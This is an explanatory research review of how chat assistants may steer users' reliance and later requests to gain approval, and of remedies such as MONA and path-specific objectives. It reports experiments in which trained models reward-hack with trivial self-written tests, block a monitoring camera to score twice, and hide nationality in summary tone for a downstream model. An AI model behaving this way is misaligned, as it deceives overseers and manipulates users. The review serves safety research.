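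Emotional dependence in this study means distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, which differs from the reliance in the checking example. Someone can hand over all their spreadsheets without missing the assistant at weekends, or be very fond of it and still check every figure. None of the four main outcomes was a rating of ChatGPT's answers, so the trial provides evidence about influence but doesn't show whether dependent users are easier to please.

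A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. It found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Averaging over all users would therefore obscure the people most likely to become dependent, much as it obscured the two gameable users in a hundred in the simulations.

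### How people rate conversations in which they defer

The Claude study comes closest to connecting reliance with approval. Besides false beliefs, Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for users handing over value judgments or personal decisions. A user might ask Claude to decide whether a friend is a good person, or have it write every message to a new partner and send them unchanged. The researchers also rated how much people seemed to depend on Claude in general. At the extreme, users asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching the message limit. The more dependent a user seemed, the more often the conversation carried one of these three risks.

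The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, the share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than the average for all rated conversations.

In the formula for average approval, V(x) appears to be higher on requests from people who are deferring to the assistant. If Claude's answers also make people defer more, that added deference would raise average approval. But the ratings don't establish that Claude's answers have this effect. They come from different people with different problems, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated answers that left the decision to them. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so it can't show whether approval rose as the user became more reliant.

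The approval disappeared when users recognized that something had gone wrong. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of such regret got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But those in which users had adopted a false belief still got more than average, presumably because most of these users hadn't noticed the mistake. Reliance can therefore raise or lower later ratings, depending on whether the user discovers the mistake.

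The risky conversations also became more common in the rated data during 2025, rising sharply around June. That would fit reliance growing gradually, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues mention that people may become more comfortable asking for advice as they get used to Claude. But new models came out at about the same time, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer plain errors, fewer users leave ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated data. The researchers could not attribute the rise to any one cause.

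They did test whether a reward used in training would favour replies that take over the user's judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations designed to elicit such replies. A preference model, also called a reward model, then picked the best reply from samples of different sizes. If it had favoured such replies, they would have made up a larger share of its picks as the samples grew. Their share hardly changed in either direction.

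This near-null result suggests that Anthropic's preference model didn't strongly favor replies that encourage deference, despite what the thumbs-up data might lead one to expect. It is useful evidence about the immediate reward, though the model that classified the replies was noisy and the prompts weren't typical of real use. Because the preference model scored only the current reply, the test couldn't detect a gain that comes later, from a user who has learned to defer. If the immediate reward is neutral, a small pressure from elsewhere, such as choosing between model versions by user retention, could decide whether such replies become more common.

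### Good reasons to rely on an assistant

Everything so far has an innocent explanation as well. People may return, delegate and check less because the assistant is good at what they need. In the checking example, the user should check an answer only if the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of looking for it:

w × (cost of an unnoticed mistake) > cost of checking

If checking an answer takes two minutes and an unnoticed mistake wastes half an hour, checking is worthwhile when more than one answer in fifteen is wrong. A user whose assistant is wrong 20% of the time should check every answer. If a new version is wrong only 5% of the time, the same user would be right to stop checking, even though a few mistakes will get through.

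A developer can't use ratings alone to distinguish this user from one who stopped checking because the assistant was flattering. Neither finds any mistakes, so both approve of every answer. To tell them apart, the developer would need to check a sample of answers independently of the users and measure how often they were wrong. If people check less while the error rate stays the same, their growing trust has no basis in the answers' accuracy.

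The experiment with imagined disputes offers some evidence that trust can grow without a good reason. An online community had judged the person in each story to be in the wrong, yet participants trusted the AI's competence 6% more when its reply contradicted that judgment. Online voters can misjudge a family quarrel, but participants evidently weren't trusting the reply because it matched an outside standard, since they put less trust in the reply that matched one.

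Sharma, McCain and colleagues also don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and a sailor with GPS who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but still controls where to go. In their account, an interaction disempowers someone only to the extent that it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. By that test, letting an assistant write a routine cover letter probably doesn't disempower someone, but letting it write a break-up message might, if the message says something they didn't mean.

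This definition is sensible, but it depends on what people really value, which is seldom clear from a transcript. The study therefore mostly counts conversations with a potential for disempowerment rather than confirmed cases. Many of those conversations may have contained good advice that the user was right to follow, which would also explain some of the extra thumbs-up.

Reliance on Claude is more plausibly justified in some subjects than in others. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out that personal decisions involve values in a way that technical ones don't. Mistakes in code are also often easier to discover. A programmer who stops reading Claude's code will often learn of an error when the program fails, and can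 start checking again. Someone who has accepted Claude's verdict that a friend is toxic, and has stopped answering the friend's calls, may never find out if the verdict was wrong.

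## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval, and other remedies

Per-request training removes the reward for steering the user's next request, but it also removes the reward for asking a clarifying question. A developer would like to restore the reward for clarifying questions without also rewarding the half-finished spreadsheet repair.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method from Google DeepMind called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The model still trains on one action at a time, but each action's score includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another language model, and makes the forecast without seeing what happens next.

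### Where the foresight comes from

In a state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards

while MONA maximizes

r(s, a) + F(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and F is the overseer's forecast, the non-myopic approval. Any planning that training instils has to come through F.

In a chat, s is the conversation so far and a is the response. A rater reads both, judges how good the response is, and forecasts how much it will help with what the user is trying to do. In the earlier example, where a request could refer to either of two spreadsheets, asking which one the user means might score 0.30 now with a forecast of 0.60, while guessing might score 0.50 with a forecast of 0.10. Asking has the higher total, 0.90 to 0.60, although guessing has the higher immediate score. With the broken formula, a rater who notices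 the same fault in the next column might forecast 0.30 for the complete answer and 0.10 for the partial repair, which would increase the complete answer's lead from 0.02 to 0.22.

Much chat training already works on one response at a time, as InstructGPT's did. A developer who trains this way would need to add only the forecast and a rule about what may go into it.

### Forecasting without looking

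The forecast must not depend on the observed consequences of the action. A rater who waited for the user's reply would know more, but an accepting reply can make bad advice look useful, as in the magnesium example.

When rewards are based on an overseer's forecast, a response can earn reward only for effects the overseer expects. If a phrase makes users less demanding a week later but the overseer doesn't know this, the phrase earns no extra reward for that effect.

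What the overseer forecasts matters just as much. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if F equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that maximizes total reward. They present this as proof that the method need not reduce performance. In the spreadsheet example, though, the steering policy has the highest total, so an overseer who accurately predicted later ratings would reward it. The overseer must instead forecast how well the response will serve the user, which is a vaguer question than how highly the user will rate the next answer.

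### What the model has an incentive to control

The formal case for MONA uses causal influence diagrams. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to infer an agent's incentives from these graphs. The nodes represent the agent's decisions, the quantities it is trying to maximize, and everything else, and the arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could do better by setting that thing directly. In a diagram with one decision, such an incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to a quantity the agent maximizes.

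Theorem 3.1 of *MONA* applies this test to both kinds of training. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on up to every later reward. The agent maximizes all those rewards, so it has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent maximizes only the immediate reward and the forecast. It has an incentive to control those two and the current state, but not later states, because they don't affect anything it maximizes.

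For a chat assistant, this means a response earns no extra reward for making the next request easier or the next rating more generous. It can still earn more by influencing the rater's forecast, and Farquhar and colleagues say the agent has an incentive to make a human rater think the action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only the training step, not a later choice between model versions based on user retention.

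### Writing tests for one's own code

Farquhar and colleagues then checked whether the missing incentive changes what a model learns. They looked for multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an undesired way by combining two or more steps that would not have earned it separately.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored each test, giving full marks if its input was valid and its expected output correct, and 0.3 if only one of these held. The score for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length, and it counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. Neither score measured whether the tests covered the whole problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation.

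Writing easy tests closely resembles steering the next request, because the tests become part of the next prompt and make the next score easier to earn. Both training methods used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning counted the code's later score toward the reward for writing the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to exploit this. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher on the model's own tests, while MONA scored higher on separate, high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

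There were earlier signs too. After 300 to 400 steps, both models looked competent, but on a problem about capitalizing words, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

The trivial tests were valid and correct, so they did not lower the ordinary model's immediate score, and MONA did not penalize them either. The models tried such tests under both methods, but under MONA they had no reason to keep writing them. The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer because Gemini was already too good at these problems to improve with training. The researchers acknowledge that this affected learning in subtle ways.

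### Blocking the camera

The other experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid. An agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each of up to 50 steps. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

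Farquhar and colleagues computed the forecast as how well an ideal agent, which pushes in a single box and stops, would do from each position. With this forecast and a horizon of one step, the trained agent behaved as intended. As they lengthened the horizon, it blocked the camera more often. Adding random errors to the forecast made the intended behaviour less reliable, but even with large errors they could find a horizon at which the agent mostly did the task and did not cheat. With no forecast, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

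Training with MONA also removed the behaviour from an agent that initially always blocked the camera, in about as many steps as an agent needed to learn the task from scratch. This matters for chat, where a developer usually starts from a model that already has habits.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, gives exact rates. Its rows for ordinary training and exact forecasts use data that the original team released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training runs.

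| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The exact forecasts came from an agent that already solved the task. Chat developers have no such agent, so Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the forecast. In the best run, the agent trained with this forecast never cheated, but it rarely did the task either. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run.

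Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Another difficulty is that one of the classifiers had learned to recognize cheating from examples, whereas MONA is attractive because the overseer shouldn't need to recognize it. Even on a grid of 16 squares, it remains an open question whether a learned forecast can make an agent competent while keeping it from cheating.

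### When the forecast depends on outcomes

A developer who lacks good forecasts might compute them. After the model in training acts, a frozen model could finish the task, and the final score could serve as the approval for the action. This looks safe because the model in training never acts again, so it can't coordinate with its future self.

When Farquhar and colleagues included the result of a later step in the approval, multi-step reward hacking came back. In their demonstration, one model summarized loan applications and a frozen model made the decisions, which were supposed to ignore nationality. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed, so the frozen model was acting on the hidden information although nobody had trained it to. Optimizing one action at a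 time didn't prevent this, because the first model's approval depended on the frozen model's decision.

A chat developer could make the same mistake by having a frozen copy of the assistant finish each conversation with a simulated user. Training would then reward the model for responses that lead the user to give the copy easy requests, much as if the model were going to answer those requests itself.

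Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, ordered roughly from most to least safe. The middle column below gives the chat version of each.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What this means in a chat | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | "Could I get this user to their goal from here?" | Good steps get no credit if the overseer could not have completed the plan |
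| Predicts the action's value, assuming the AI continues | "Will this help, given that the assistant will handle the follow-ups?" | Good ideas that surprise the overseer still go unrewarded |
| Delegates the prediction, for example to a prediction market | Specialists bet on how the conversation will score | They may foresee that a trick will score well and never mention the trick |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The rater takes over the conversation | The response can nudge the rater into completing the trick |
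| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulator | The assistant talks to a simulated user | Most of the ordinary incentives return |
| Plays out the real task and uses the final reward | The developer waits for the real user and adds up the scores | The method is now ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that the second row will often be the right choice, and they used it in their main experiments. CollabLLM's simulated continuations belong in the fifth row. Its fixed goals and reference solutions provide protection there that the scoring method alone does not.

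Keeping outcomes out of the approval makes raters easier to persuade. A rater who saw a simulated month in which magnesium did nothing for the user's sleep would be harder to impress with a confident answer. Other researchers have proposed showing raters simulated outcomes for this reason, as a remedy for sycophancy. Farquhar and colleagues reply that it is safer to have raters forecast without seeing outcomes and to improve their judgment by other means. But when ordinary users are given persuasive answers, information about outcomes is often the best defence a rater has.

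### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent flattery that wins approval within a single response. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, and recommend combining it with scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI output they could not easily judge alone. They also argue that single-step tricks are usually easier to spot than multi-step ones, provided the developer keeps each step small enough to evaluate. That may be true compared with a plan spread over twenty messages, but the hurried readers who accepted wrong answers about long passages were judging one answer at a time and still missed most of the errors.

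Asking for a forecast may even make the rater easier to persuade. The rater has to judge a future that nobody has observed, so a response that promises better sleep within two weeks can raise both parts of its score. Farquhar and colleagues let the model explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer decides, and accept that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

A model may also steer users without being rewarded for it. It can carry over habits from earlier training or pursue the aims of a character its developer gave it. It can also stumble on a response that gets a high reward now and happens to increase later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues concede that they can't prove MONA rules out any particular class of multi-step trick. They argue that finding a trick by accident is much less dangerous than training a model to search for one, and that long tricks that look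 good but are harmful are hard to find by luck. This argument is reasonable for elaborate schemes but less so for something as simple as leaving a job half done.

The opposite worry is that MONA discards good ideas along with bad ones. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A human overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss but show that it is limited. If the forecast reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert by the measured reward, and may do better. People can also often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have devised, so a tutoring assistant would lose only the methods whose point its raters can't see.

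Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of their day, because they thought the harm from undetected tricks was still limited. They advised developers to try monitoring for bad behaviour and correcting it first, except where a developer cares greatly about some safety property, can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor. Gradual steering of users partly fits that exception, since it is hard to notice in any one transcript. Whether preventing it is worth the lost performance depends on how often it happens, which nobody has measured.

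### Cutting the path through the user

MONA removes every later reward from training. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) had earlier proposed keeping later rewards but ignoring the part that comes from changing the user. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want from it and easy to manipulate it harmfully. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

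Their objective compares the model's action with some default action, such as a plain reply. It asks how much reward would follow if the model took the action but the delicate part developed as it would have after the default:

score of a = expected reward after a, with the user's state as it would have been after the default

Suppose a plain answer scores 0.80 now and the answer to the next request scores 0.70. A soothing answer scores 0.78 now but leaves the user less critical, so the next answer scores 0.95 instead of the 0.70 an uninfluenced user would have given it. An ordinary two-turn sum is higher for the soothing answer (1.73 versus 1.50). The path-specific objective uses the uninfluenced user's score for the next answer, so it is higher for the plain answer (1.50 versus 1.48).

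But although the objective removes the incentive to influence the user, the AI's answers can still influence them. If raters like soothing answers enough to give this one 0.82, it wins by 1.52 to 1.50, and the user still becomes less critical. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and say the method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. That may hold for a settled political opinion, but it would be a poor assumption about someone in the early stages of a delusion.

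The score is also hard to obtain because it requires a rating from a user who has read the soothing answer but thinks as though they had read the plain one, and no such user exists. Experiments can provide the score only for effects that last a single step. For longer effects, the developer needs a trustworthy causal model of the user. MONA needs only a rater willing to make a forecast.

### Choosing whose preferences count

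Another approach is to judge the assistant by a fixed standard, so that a user whose preferences it has changed can't reward it for the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could be given when people's preferences can shift, and find a flaw in each.

The simplest of these fixed standards is to score the whole conversation by the preferences the user had at the start. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining on his newer preferences may not help, because by then the assistant may have reinforced the old ones.

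To allow for growth, one could score each moment by the preferences the user would probably have had by then without the assistant. This fails for Derek, an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but left to himself he never pursues it, so his natural preferences continue to favour poetry. An assistant that serves those preferences will push him to become a poet. He then hates it and loses 10 points per step by his new preferences, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he would still have favoured poetry if he had never become a poet.

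The most cautious proposal considers only policies that pass the strict test described earlier, which requires every version of the user to prefer the result to having no assistant. From these, the developer picks one that can't be made better for one version of the user without making it worse for another. This approach would have protected Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it would also have kept him from the opera, because his earlier self objects to both.

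The cases of Charlie and Derek show why a developer can't solve the problem by choosing a better time to ask people what they want. MONA still requires that choice, though it appears not to, because a rater who predicts that a response will be useful to Derek must have some view about whether his earlier or later preferences count.

### What users can do

Users can also resist being steered. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead they would have to think for resistance to be worthwhile. In Shirali's mathematical model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The algorithm's objective is long engagement, and it learns from whether people engage. One example is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while their progress stalls.

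Suppose the tempting kind of answer is worth r_a to the user and the less tempting kind is worth more, r_b. The user can refuse the tempting kind, which costs r_a each time but teaches the algorithm what they want. If most other users pull the algorithm the other way, refusing is worthwhile only for someone whose planning horizon, in steps, exceeds

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

If the better answer is worth 10 and the tempting one 8, a user must look more than 5 steps ahead to resist the tempting one. If the tempting one is worth 9, the user must look more than 10 steps ahead. Resisting is therefore hardest when the tempting answer is nearly as good, because each refusal gives up a lot for a small later gain. Users who don't look far enough ahead serve the algorithm's aim instead of their own.

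A slightly inconvenient signal, such as an extra button for expressing disinterest, makes this easier because it lets users tell the algorithm what they want without always refusing the tempting answer. In the example with values of 10 and 8, if people spend twice as long on the tempting kind and using the button reduces the value to the user by 1, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

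A chat user could do the equivalent by leaving a flattering conversation early, or by pressing a "too agreeable" button if the developer provides one and trains on it. It is uncertain how much this would help, because Shirali's results are purely theoretical. They also assume that users know which answers are good for them, and someone who believes the magnesium answer has no reason to press the button.

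### Randomizing users and scoring what they ask next

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a chat assistant changes later requests in ways that would raise the approval it receives. A developer could run one with tools it already has. The test would adapt Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence to compare two assistants, instead of comparing one assistant with no assistant.

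The developer would randomly assign users, not individual messages, to response policy A or B and keep them there for several weeks. A might be the current assistant and B a version trained with blind forecasts. The developer would then collect the opening messages of the users' later conversations. Opening messages are the cleanest evidence because they contain no text from either assistant, although they don't show any steering within a conversation.

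Next, one fixed model, with no access to the users' history, would answer the requests from both groups. Independent raters who don't know which group a request came from would score the answers. If V(x) is the fixed model's average score on request x, the difference between the groups is

D = Σ [p_B(x) − p_A(x)]V(x)

The same model answers every request, so D can't reflect how well A or B responds. It measures only whether the requests have become easier for that model, so the model should resemble the assistants in the test. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, a rise in the easy share from 50% to 60% would give a D of 0.035. If users' average scores typically differ by about 0.2, detecting this reliably would take about 500 users per group. Detecting a D of 0.005 would take about 25,000 per group, which a large chatbot company could manage.

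Requests may get easier because B has taught people to ask more clearly, which isn't a bad sign. So the raters should also mark repeated requests for the same help and requests that rest on a false claim, and the developer could check whether an earlier answer was responsible. Requests will also look easier if B drives away users who have hard questions, even though nobody's wants have changed. Comparing each user's requests with their own from before the test would help to distinguish this from a change in what users want, as would reporting how many people left each group.

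After those weeks, the developer could switch everyone to the fixed model and ask the users themselves to rate its answers. If group B gives higher ratings than group A to answers that independent raters consider equally good, B has made its users easier to please. This would reveal the lenient judgment that comes with misplaced trust, which D alone can't detect.

Even a clear result would show only that B influences its users and that this raises its scores. To test whether training encouraged the influence, the developer could train A and B from the same starting model on the same kinds of conversation, counting later scores toward earlier responses only for B. If B's users then drifted toward easier requests and A's did not, counting the later scores would be the likely cause.
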